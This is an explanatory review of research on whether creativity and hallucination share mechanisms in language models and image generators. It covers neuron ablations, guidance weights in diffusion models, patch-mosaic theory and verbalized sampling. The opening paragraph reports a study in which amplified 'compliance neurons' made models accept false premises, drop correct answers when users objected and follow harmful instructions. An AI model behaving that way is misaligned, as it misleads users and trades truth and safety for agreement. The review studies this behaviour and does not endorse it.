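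The researchers then amplified the neurons by up to a factor of three. The models generally accepted false premises more often, such as that cats have feathers. They also abandoned correct answers more often when a user disputed them, and followed harmful instructions more often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a tendency to comply with the user, even at the expense of the truth.

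This could also explain some of Glazer and colleagues' results. They prompted the model to avoid the obvious plot, so a model that follows instructions less closely would write less surprising stories. If it were also less prone to answer whenever prompted, it might make different mistakes on quiz questions. Nobody has checked whether the creative components and the compliance neurons overlap.

The later paper *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution about any such list of components. The researchers repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination, but other neurons could have done so too. In the general model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When the researchers used a method that spreads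 weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons.

Disabling the selected neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, although accuracy should rise if those neurons cause hallucinations. Disabling random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Accuracy may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that predict correct answers. More generally, an ablation can show that a model uses a component for some ability, but not that the ability is located there or that other components couldn't take over.

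### Trying to separate creativity from knowledge

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to make six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters more creative without making them less knowledgeable. Their method changes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and needs only pairs of short prompts, such as "Surprise me." and "Be precise." It calculates each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives and adding up the results over the prompts. It then selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others, and scales them up by a fixed factor.

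This improved scores on the Divergent Association Task by up to 14 percentile points relative to people. In a study with 720 participants, it also made the alternative uses that the models suggested for objects more original and surprising, though less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 3.13 points on average.

To protect the models' knowledge, the researchers then added 20 MMLU questions to the non-creative prompts, so that the method would not change weights important for answering them. This halved the number of weights it changed. Creativity scores rose by another 1.33 percentile points, but MMLU accuracy fell by a further 0.71 points. Schapiro and colleagues take this as evidence that creativity and factual reasoning are entangled in the weights, although they add that the result could be due to how they score importance.

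If sparing the supposedly important weights makes a model's knowledge worse, the score may not identify the weights that matter for knowledge. The researchers also chose the settings that worked best for creativity, without checking whether others would give nearly the same gain with no loss of knowledge. The test compares only these two selections, so it doesn't show how many points a model would lose from enlarging an equal number of random weights. This failed attempt to separate creativity from knowledge is some evidence that the two are entangled, but many other methods remain untried.

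### Three ways to reduce hallucination

If hallucination and creativity always rose and fell together, any method that reduces one would reduce the other. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly this and found that it depends on the method. They tested three:

- *Chain of Verification* (CoVe) has the model write a draft, think of questions that would check the draft, answer them, and then revise.
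- *Decoding by Contrasting Layers* (DoLa) compares the model's final prediction with the one it would make from an earlier layer, and favors tokens that gained probability in between. Suppose the early layer gives "Sydney" 40% and "Canberra" 5% as the capital of Australia, and the last layer gives them 45% and 35%. "Sydney" grew by a factor of 1.1 and "Canberra" by a factor of 7, so DoLa picks "Canberra".
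- *Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. Here it added three passages.

The researchers measured *convergent* creativity, which is solving the problem correctly within the rules, and *divergent* creativity, which is finding unusual solutions. Their first benchmark, NeoCoder, has 199 programming problems, each with up to five restrictions on the techniques a program may use. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass all tests and obey the restrictions. Its divergent score is the average share of a program's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. On the second benchmark, CS4, the divergent score is the product of the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences.

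The programming test covered five models and the story test covered three. The table gives the change in divergent creativity as a percentage of each model's score without the method.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | up to +12.5 for Llama 1B, +2 to +4 for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3 to +2 for Mistral 7B | +5 to +8 for both Llama models, about +2 for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | mostly −2.5 to −0.5 | about −8 for Llama 1B, −3 to −2 for the others |
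| RAG | −5 to +3, with no clear trend | not tested |

None of the methods changed convergent creativity much. Their effects on divergent creativity were small except in the smallest model, and that model's gain is hard to interpret because the programming score doesn't require a program to work. A broken program with strange techniques counts as highly divergent. The weak effect of retrieval may be specific to this test. The problems are written as little stories, while the collection consisted largely of tutorials and documentation, so the retrieved passages may not have been relevant.

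Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa suppresses creativity because it subtracts what early layers contribute. They trained simple classifiers on the activity of the attention heads, and those for the early layers best predicted unusual solutions. Strengthening the five most predictive layers and weakening the five least predictive ones increased divergent creativity without lowering convergent creativity. This suggests that novelty and correctness can be separated inside a model. However, classifiers trained on Llama's outputs didn't help with Qwen-Coder, which required its own.

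Truncation might be a simpler explanation for some of the variety lost with DoLa. As the paper describes it, the method also applies the same cutoff as min-p with a fraction of 0.1, while the ordinary outputs came from the full distribution at temperature 1. A comparison with plain min-p would show how much of the loss comes from truncation.

The study reports creativity scores but no hallucination scores, so it can't show how much each method improved accuracy in these tests, or whether CoVe improved both accuracy and creativity.

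CoVe is also compatible with shared components. It runs the same unaltered model several times, so the same components could produce a bold draft and then help find its mistakes. The MIT Press Reader's *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* makes the related point that human creativity involves a search for something not yet known. Such a search needs evaluation as well as new ideas, and a hallucination supplies at most a new idea.

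### How the two vary across settings

Earlier studies compared outputs without changing individual components. Glazer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues, which found that creativity and hallucination rise and fall together across decoding settings. The study took answers from successive layers of a model instead of only the last one, checked them for truth and variety, and sorted them into creative and hallucinated ones. Because each answer goes into only one group, the result describes a model's whole set of answers and doesn't show that the same process produced both groups.

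In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship changes with the setting. They gave six models 100 open-ended tasks from ten fields of science, such as designing a transport system based on quantum levitation, and collected ten short answers per task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 graded the answers. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" contained errors, contradicted science or missed the point of the question. The table gives the percentage of each type for two of the models.

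| Setting | GPT-4o, intelligent | GPT-4o, defective | DeepSeek-V3, intelligent | DeepSeek-V3, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, T = 1 | 9.6 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 3.2 |
| Strict prompt, T = 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| With retrieval | 7.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 9.3 | 0.4 | 17.0 | 1.9 |
| Relaxed prompt | 18.6 | 0.5 | 22.2 | 2.1 |

Lowering the temperature made both intelligent and defective answers less common in all five models that allowed the setting, and retrieval did the same in all six. This familiar tradeoff did not hold for the relaxed prompt, which no longer asked for feasibility and logical rigor. With that prompt, intelligent answers became more common and defective ones less common in every model.

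The two categories are defined more loosely than their names suggest. A true, original idea with high scores would count as an "intelligent hallucination", and the defective answers include irrelevant ones, such as a response to the quantum levitation task that recommends cooperating with local governments on regulations and land use. A strict prompt that demands feasibility might encourage this kind of answer, so the relaxed prompt could have kept the models on topic without making them more truthful. The same models also both produced and judged the answers.

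In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues make a more useful distinction between false statements and statements nobody can yet verify. Naming the wrong host country for a World Cup is an error, but a model that proposes an untested mechanism for a disease has done what the user wanted, even though it can't cite evidence. The quiz questions Glazer and colleagues used test only for false statements, so they can't show whether the creative components help with hypotheses that turn out to be true.

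### An experiment that could separate them

The overlap that Glazer and colleagues measured is incomplete, which makes a direct test possible. Let c be the creativity direction and h the hallucination direction, both scaled to length 1. The part of h that has nothing to do with c is

r = h − (h · c) c

With a similarity of 0.74, this remainder, r, has a length of √(1 − 0.74²), or about 0.67. With 0.69, its length is about 0.72. Removing the creative part therefore leaves most of the hallucination direction's length. Researchers could steer a model away from r and measure accuracy and creativity again.

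If the answers became more accurate and the stories stayed as inventive, creativity and hallucination would be separable in that model, despite the shared part. If accuracy improved only when creativity fell, the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger. If the remainder affected neither accuracy nor creativity, that would suggest that only the shared part matters.

For the result to be convincing, people would have to rate the stories for quality as well as originality, because embedding distance doesn't show whether a turn is inventive or confusing. Graders of the factual answers would have to accept every true answer and count "I don't know" separately from an error. The test should also include tasks that require both abilities, such as proposing explanations for experimental results that came out after the model's training data ended.

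Failing to separate hallucination from creativity in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters would not establish that they are inseparable. Training might have put both in the same place because nothing rewarded the model for keeping them apart. A stronger test would train copies of a model to answer more accurately while penalizing any loss of originality in their stories, and repeat this at several sizes. If accuracy and originality could improve together, the overlap in today's small models would be a result of how developers trained them.

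## Image generators: guidance strength, variety and malformed pictures

Image generators allow a more precise test of whether novelty and error have the same source, because researchers can calculate almost exactly which picture some small generators will produce from a given random input. Image generators also commonly have a setting called the guidance weight, which works like temperature in reverse. Raising it usually makes the pictures cleaner and more alike.

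### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, a network receives pictures with random noise added and learns to predict the clean originals by minimizing the squared error. Many different originals could have produced the same very noisy picture, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which is blurry.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeats two operations. It predicts the clean picture, then moves part of the way toward that prediction. If σ is the current noise level and σ′ is the next, lower one, then

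new picture = (σ′/σ) × current picture + (1 − σ′/σ) × predicted clean picture

A step from noise level 10 to 8 keeps 80% of the current picture and adds 20% of the prediction. Early steps settle the layout and later ones fill in the detail. In this version of the procedure, only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt always give the same picture.

### The truncation trick

An earlier kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN), turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN and a way to trade its variety for quality, called the *truncation trick*. During training, the random numbers come from a bell curve. When the model generates pictures, the trick redraws any number farther from zero than a chosen threshold. As the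 threshold approaches zero, all pictures of the same class become nearly identical.

Brock and colleagues used two scores, both based on an image classifier. The *Inception Score* is high if the classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. BigGAN receives the class as an input, so the labels vary anyway, and the score can be high even if all its pictures of dogs look the same.

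The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) does respond to this. The classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the means and spreads of those numbers for real and generated pictures. With a single number per picture, FID would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better, and both malformed pictures and a lack of variety raise it. For example, if the real pictures had a standard deviation of 1 and the generated ones 0.5, with equal means, the FID would be 0.25.

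At a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, BigGAN had an FID of 8.7 and an Inception Score of 99 without truncation. Mild truncation improved both, to 7.7 and 127. The setting with the highest Inception Score, 206, had an FID of 25.

### Classifier-free guidance

Diffusion models had no equally simple control. Scaling their predictions or reducing the noise during sampling only made the pictures blurry. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, solved this by training one network to work both with and without a label, which they did by removing the label from a random 10% to 20% of the training examples. At each step, the network makes both predictions, and the sampler uses

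guided prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

A weight w of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a larger weight moves the result further from the unprompted prediction. (Ho and Salimans use a weight that is lower by 1.) If the model predicts a pixel brightness of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.6 with it, a weight of 4 gives 0.9. This overshoot is one reason strongly guided pictures often have garish colors.

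In terms of probabilities, guidance favors pictures that the prompt makes much more likely:

p(picture | prompt) × [p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)]^(w − 1)

Suppose a model asked for a castle draws a typical castle 60% of the time, an unusual one 30% and a malformed one 10%. The prompt makes these outcomes 100, 50 and 10 times as likely as they would be without it. At w = 3, the formula gives 89%, 11% and 0.15%. Malformed castles almost disappear, but unusual ones also become much rarer, because the prompt raises their probability by a smaller factor than it does for typical ones. Real samplers don't follow this formula exactly, and they can drop whole kinds of pictures that the formula would keep.

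Ho and Salimans measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The table gives their results for 128 × 128 pixel images generated in 256 steps.

| Weight w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores, but adding more improves one and worsens the other. Real photographs of this size have an Inception Score of about 166, so the pictures generated at a weight of 5 are much easier to classify than real ones. They show what is typical of a class more clearly than most real examples do. Guidance also trades variety for quality in diffusion models that write text, as Buzzard (2025) found in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*.

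### Scoring fidelity and variety separately

FID combines fidelity and variety in one score, so many studies also report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of generated pictures that closely resemble some real picture, and *recall* is the share of real pictures that closely resemble some generated one. A separate network measures the resemblance. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) reports that the usual method strongly underestimates both scores even when the real and generated pictures come from the same distribution. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing settings than as literal percentages.

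*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that raising the guidance weight from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly published model, lowered both recall and the Vendi score. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) also reports a visible loss of variety in a newer model, FLUX.2.

*Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last column of the table is based on 1,458 votes by 41 people on which of two pictures was better. Dashes mark unreported values.

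| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | Rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1.6 | 13.40 | 0.665 | – | 874 |
| Constant, 2.4 | 15.60 | 0.722 | – | 985 |
| Constant, 4.14 | 20.15 | 0.748 | 0.570 | 1048 |
| Constant, 11.5 | 23.26 | 0.722 | – | – |
| Middle steps only, 4.5 | 15.80 | 0.734 | 0.588 | 992 |
| Rising during sampling, 4.5 | 13.91 | 0.733 | 0.621 | 959 |

Precision peaks at a weight of about 4, so very strong guidance makes the pictures less realistic as well as less varied. Recall, measured with a different network than in the table, was highest at a weight of 1, the lowest tested. Very strong guidance may make pictures less realistic because it amplifies the network's mistakes. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a one-dimensional example in which both predictions are almost perfect, yet strong guidance pushes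 most samples outside the range of the data.

The effect of guidance also depends on when it is applied. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces the variety of whole scenes in early steps and the variety of details in late steps. Raising the weight gradually gave much better recall than a constant weight of 4.14, with slightly lower precision. It also gave a better FID-like score than the best constant weight (213.5 compared with 227.1), based on the same features as the table's precision and recall, so this schedule probably shifts the frontier outward.

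People nevertheless preferred the constant weight of 4.14. It led the weight with the best FID by 174 points, which means it would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. But each vote compared two single pictures, so voters couldn't notice when a setting produced nearly the same picture every time. Backour and colleagues suspect that developers mostly choose their published weights by eye. If so, developers probably choose stronger guidance than they would if they looked at many pictures per prompt.

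### Guiding a model with a worse version of itself

Karras, Aittala and colleagues argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) that classifier-free guidance does two things. It makes the picture fit the prompt better, which reduces variety, and it pushes the picture away from what a worse model would produce. The worse model is the one that works without a prompt or label. Its task is harder and gets less of the training, so its predictions are much less accurate. One of their models had an FID of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without.

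Their method, *autoguidance*, keeps only the second effect. It uses the same formula but replaces the unprompted prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the model given the same prompt. Training penalizes a diffusion model heavily for leaving out any kind of training picture, so the model assigns some probability to regions it has learned badly, which produces malformed pictures. A weaker version should make the same mistakes more often.

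In the castle example, suppose the weak model draws typical, unusual and malformed castles 40%, 20% and 40% of the time. The main model draws typical and unusual castles 1.5 times as often as the weak one, and malformed castles a quarter as often. At w = 3, guidance changes the main model's 60%, 30% and 10% to about 66.5%, 33.2% and 0.3%. Malformed castles are almost gone, and typical castles are still twice as common as unusual ones.

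This depends on the weak model producing good pictures in the right proportions. If it instead produced the three kinds 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, the result would be 89%, 11% and 0.2%, about the same loss of variety as with classifier-free guidance.

Karras and colleagues tested autoguidance on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. The feature distance in the table works like FID but compares the pictures with a newer network, DINOv2.

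| Method | Small model, FID | Small model, feature distance | Largest model, FID | Largest model, feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 68.64 | 1.91 | 42.84 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 | 52.32 | 1.81 | 33.09 |
| The same, middle steps only | 1.68 | 46.25 | 1.40 | 29.16 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 | 1.25 | 24.18 |

The small model with autoguidance had a better FID than the largest model with either form of classifier-free guidance. Training the small model's guiding model added only 3.6% to the training compute. Autoguidance also works without labels, improving the FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

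In a controlled test, the researchers deliberately damaged a good model. Randomly disabling 5% of its units raised the FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and disabling 10% raised it to 15.00. Using the 10% model to guide the 5% model brought the FID back to 2.55. Guidance didn't help when one model had disabled units and the other had extra noise in its input, so the two models have to share the same kind of fault for guidance to work.

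The evidence that autoguidance preserves variety is less direct. It consists of FID scores, sample pictures and results on an artificial two-dimensional dataset. Karras and colleagues left measuring precision and recall to future work.

### Later tests of autoguidance

*Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measured precision and recall for a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Stronger autoguidance improved precision but could lower recall, so autoguidance doesn't always preserve variety. In image generation, *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that colors became over-saturated above a guidance weight of about 2. A modified version raised this limit to between 2.5 and 3.

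Developers of large image generators rarely publish early versions that could serve as the weak model, and *AudioMoG* (2025) notes that a suitable one can be hard to make. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) randomly disables units in the main model to get the weaker prediction, so it needs no second model. Karras and colleagues had found that artificial damage of this general kind did not produce a useful guide for a real model.

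*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) reports that autoguidance worked in diffusion models for text only when the guide came from a very early stage of training, when it still repeated the same phrases over and over. Guides from later stages, which behaved more like the main model, pushed the main model too far.

Backour and colleagues dispute the explanation that guidance corrects errors. If it did, the guided prediction should be closer to the clean picture, but the published guidance weight for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium raised the prediction error at every step, by up to a factor of four, even though the final pictures looked better.

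They propose that guidance restores missing variation. A network that predicts averages gives predictions that vary less than real pictures do. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the best prediction is always 0.5. They therefore choose the weight at which the guided predictions vary as much as the data:

variance of guided predictions = variance of real pictures

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives a weight of 7.44, close to the published 7.5. Across eleven models for pictures, video, sound and motion, the calculated weights had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published ones. The researchers also guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another model, CommonCanvas, away from each other. Both improved, though this did not happen with every pair of models. The improvement in both is hard to explain if guidance only moves a model away from a worse model's errors.

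Restoring the variation of predictions doesn't necessarily make the finished pictures more varied. The difference between two fixed networks' predictions is similar for similar noisy pictures, so amplifying it pushes those pictures in much the same direction. Backour and colleagues tested this on artificial data with ten clusters by adding random pushes of the right size to the predictions, with similar pushes for nearby samples. The samples remained realistic but gathered in fewer clusters. If this explanation is right, autoguidance should also reduce variety somewhat, because it too amplifies the difference between two fixed networks. The recall results for molecules are consistent with this, but a direct test would compare the recall of autoguidance and classifier-free guidance at equal precision.

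### New pictures from old patches

Guidance changes how often a model makes unusual or broken pictures, but doesn't explain how it makes new ones at all. A perfectly trained diffusion model would only copy. With a finite set of training pictures, the prediction with the lowest error is an average of those pictures in which picture i has a weight proportional to

exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

where dᵢ is its distance from the current noisy picture. Suppose two training pictures have squared distances of 4 and 6. At a noise level of 10, they have almost equal weights, but at 0.5 the closer one has about 55 times the weight of the other. Each step toward the closer picture increases its weight further, until the model reproduces it.

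*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) concludes that any originality must come from a failure to reach this optimum. It studies convolutional networks, which have two built-in restrictions. *Locality* means that the network predicts each pixel using only a patch of nearby pixels. *Equivariance* means that it treats every position in the picture the same way.

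The best prediction under these restrictions uses the same formula but compares patches instead of whole pictures. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the central pixels of all training patches, wherever they were in the original pictures, so distant parts of the new picture can come from different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. A model with equivariance but not locality would produce only shifted copies of training pictures.

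In the simplest example, the training set has one black picture and one white one, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture must have the majority color of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick meet this condition. In a picture with 32 rows, coloring each of the 16 pairs of rows black or white already gives 65,536 pictures from two training examples.

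### How well the theory predicts real outputs

Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's pictures with those from trained networks, using the same starting noise for both. They tested two kinds of convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets, on pictures about 30 pixels wide. The table shows the median r², where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
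| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The theory needs no training, but the researchers adjusted its patch size to match the networks at each noise level. For the U-Net trained on faces, they also had to restrict each patch to its original position, which gave the theory's faces more structure. That network's predictions can depend on the whole picture, including the edges, which indicate where each pixel is.

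The theory also reproduces some of the networks' faults. The networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the theory produced the same extra limbs from the same noise. The patches shrink during sampling, to less than about 5 pixels across in the late steps, so by then the number of legs forming elsewhere can't affect whether a region becomes a leg.

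This is the clearest case of a shared cause in the research on novelty and error, because a single calculation produces both the new combinations and particular mistakes. The evidence from language models consists mainly of overlapping components and directions. The image result is narrow in scope, though, because the pictures are tiny and the extra limbs are only examples, which don't show how many faults locality explains.

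### Whether long-range information removes the faults

Many image generators also use attention, which lets each part of a picture depend on distant parts. Kamb and Ganguli compared their theory's predictions with the outputs of a U-Net that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole training pictures. In the largest group of outputs, the network turned something close to the predicted mosaic into a coherent object. Long-range information therefore seems to remove some faults without removing novelty, although the researchers judged coherence by eye.

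Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained U-Nets on 1,000 pictures of faces and varied the maximum distance at which two pixels could affect each other. The network with the widest range mostly copied training pictures, the one with the narrowest drew distorted faces, and the standard one in between drew fairly realistic new faces. A larger training set would probably make copying harder, so a wide range may be less of a problem for large generators.

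Restrictions other than locality can also produce novelty. Levine and Weiss trained networks in which every pixel could affect every other, but all information had to pass through a narrow layer. The network copied its 1,000 training pictures when this layer was 1,000 units wide, but produced new faces that lacked detail when it was 500 or 100 units wide. Some restriction has to prevent copying, and the resulting fault depends on which one is used. Locality can give a figure an extra leg, whereas a narrow layer blurs it.

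Adding attention doesn't guarantee that a network will use distant pixels. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lukoianov and colleagues showing that reliance on nearby pixels can come from the training pictures. In natural photographs, nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise, so even the best linear method relies mainly on them. For faces aligned to the same position, that method also uses distant pixels. A generator with attention could therefore still draw extra limbs if distant pixels were of little help during training.

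*Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a technique that could help test this in larger generators. It limits attention in a trained model to a small window around each part of the picture. Researchers could gradually widen the window, only in the late stages of sampling, and count both malformed limbs and near-copies of training pictures. If malformed limbs became rarer and near-copies did not become more common, it would be possible to reduce the faults without losing novelty. The window isn't a strict limit, because information can still travel farther by passing through several layers.

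## Verbalized sampling and other ways to vary the idea instead of the word

A language model normally makes a random draw at every token, whereas an image generator can take all its randomness from the starting noise and compute the rest of the picture deterministically. If a user raises the temperature to get an unusual premise for a story, the temperature is still just as high 400 words later, when the model needs to spell the hero's name correctly. Several methods instead vary the idea at the start and let the model write it out at an ordinary temperature.

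Variety takes few random draws. Choosing evenly among 1,000 premises takes about as much randomness as ten coin flips, and the model chooses only once, so the risk of error from that choice doesn't grow with the length of the text. Models still make mistakes at low temperatures, though. A chat model asked to invent a premise also tends to return to a favorite, such as the lighthouse, so each method needs a way to produce others.

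### Asking for a list with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias in human ratings. They proposed *verbalized sampling*, which changes only the prompt. The user asks the model for five responses, sampled at random from the full range of possible responses, with a probability for each. The user or a program then draws one from the list, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities. For brainstorming, the user can keep all five and ask again.

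Verbalized sampling can work even if the model has collapsed completely and always gives its most probable output. Such a model might answer "heads" every time someone asks it to flip a coin. When someone asks it for the possible results with their probabilities, it might answer "heads 0.5, tails 0.5" every time. The second output is just as fixed as the first, but a random draw from it is a fair coin flip. Likewise, the most likely reply to a request for one joke about coffee is a particular joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five is a list, and people rarely write lists that repeat the same joke.

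Zhang and colleagues prove what each kind of prompt can achieve with a fully collapsed model. A request for one answer returns the base model's most probable answer. A request for a list can at best give the listed answers equal chances, whereas a list with probabilities can also represent an uneven distribution. The proof doesn't show that the model will state the right probabilities. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, and the researchers averaged ten lists. The averages were close to the states' relative frequencies in a public collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. Some states appear in text much more often than others, so matching the training text doesn't mean choosing states evenly.

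The prompt can also substitute for the temperature setting, which the strongest commercial models no longer offer. A user can ask for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10. In the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds gave more variety.

### What happened to quality

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 outputs per prompt. They measured diversity by embedding distance and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, to grade quality. The table averages the published results over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes. Each cell gives diversity, then quality.

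| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 / 61.9 | 22.3 / 59.7 | 30.0 / 84.0 |
| List of five | 18.3 / 61.2 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 57.5 / 83.9 |
| List of five with probabilities | 21.9 / 61.0 | 34.7 / 56.5 | 62.5 / 82.8 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 / 64.7 | 38.2 / 57.4 | 62.9 / 83.0 |
| The same, over several turns | 23.2 / 66.4 | 36.0 / 59.0 | 62.8 / 81.7 |

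Most of the added variety comes from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list raised diversity by 27.5 points, and adding probabilities raised it by another 5. For poems, the list added 6.9 points and the probabilities added another 3.6.

Average quality barely changed for poems and jokes and fell by about 3 points for stories. It fell more for weaker models. Llama 3.1 70B's score for poems dropped from 48.7 to 41.5 with the basic version of verbalized sampling, and GPT-4.1 Mini's score for stories dropped from 50.1 to 43.4, while OpenAI's o3 had no drop on either task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated request makes the task harder, and that capable models handle this better. When they varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for two models writing poems, verbalized sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than the other prompts, so it does more than trade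 quality for diversity.

A few very bad outputs can have little effect on an average. If 5% of the poems had become worthless and the rest had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only about 3 points, which is easy to miss among differences of this size. The study doesn't report how many outputs fell below an acceptable level. People rated diversity but not quality. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave pairs of poems an average of 1.90 for direct requests, 2.07 for plain lists and 2.39 for lists with probabilities. For jokes, plain lists scored 2.93, and adding probabilities raised this only to 3.01.

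Zhang and colleagues measured correctness on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. Verbalized sampling covered more of the right answers, and nearly all answers were correct with every prompt. These questions require no reasoning or outside knowledge, so they are unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy. In separate tests, they also report that the method did not harm factual accuracy or safety. For a question with one right answer, taking the most probable answer on the list is usually safer than drawing one at random, for the same reason that greedy decoding is safer than sampling.

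In another test, researchers trained smaller models on competition math questions written by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each wrote 1,000. The smaller models' average accuracy on three math benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from lists with probabilities. The variety was therefore useful, but not every question made sense. In one of the nine examples printed in the paper, point D lies on side BC of a triangle and line AD is supposed to bisect the angle at C, which is impossible because the bisector would have to pass through C.

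### Whether the probabilities matter

If most of the gain comes from the list, a user might do just as well without the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* by asking models to list all the answers they could think of, with and without a probability for each. They put these instructions either in the user's message or in the *system prompt*, a separate set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation. The original verbalized sampling instructions were in the system prompt.

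Their measure, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality score of all distinct answers divided by the best possible total. For questions with a fixed set of answers, it is the share of right answers found. The table gives the percentages after 50 answers. For the open-ended requests, 200 different perfect answers would score 100%, so 50 answers can score at most 25%.

| Prompt | Fixed answers, Llama 8B | Fixed answers, GPT-4o | Open-ended, Llama 8B | Open-ended, GPT-4o |
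|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 88.56 | 89.80 | 10.00 | 11.01 |
| List with probabilities | 89.83 | 84.26 | 9.24 | 8.65 |
| List, system prompt | 72.00 | 68.12 | 8.91 | 7.30 |
| List with probabilities, system prompt | 79.16 | 68.59 | 9.05 | 7.30 |

On open-ended requests, the plain list did best with both models, and adding probabilities to it reduced GPT-4o's coverage by about a fifth. In the system prompt, adding probabilities made no difference to GPT-4o's open-ended score and improved Llama's results on the fixed questions. In most of these comparisons, the placement of the instructions mattered more than the probabilities. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling performs about as well as their plain list or worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

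Differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers at a time in most of their tests and measured embedding distance, while Liu and colleagues asked for as many as possible and counted distinct answers weighted by quality. The later comparison covers only two models, neither recent, and leaves out the versions with reasoning or several turns, which did best on poems. Asking for several answers in one reply is a well-supported way to get variety, but the value of also asking for probabilities seems to depend on the model and the task.

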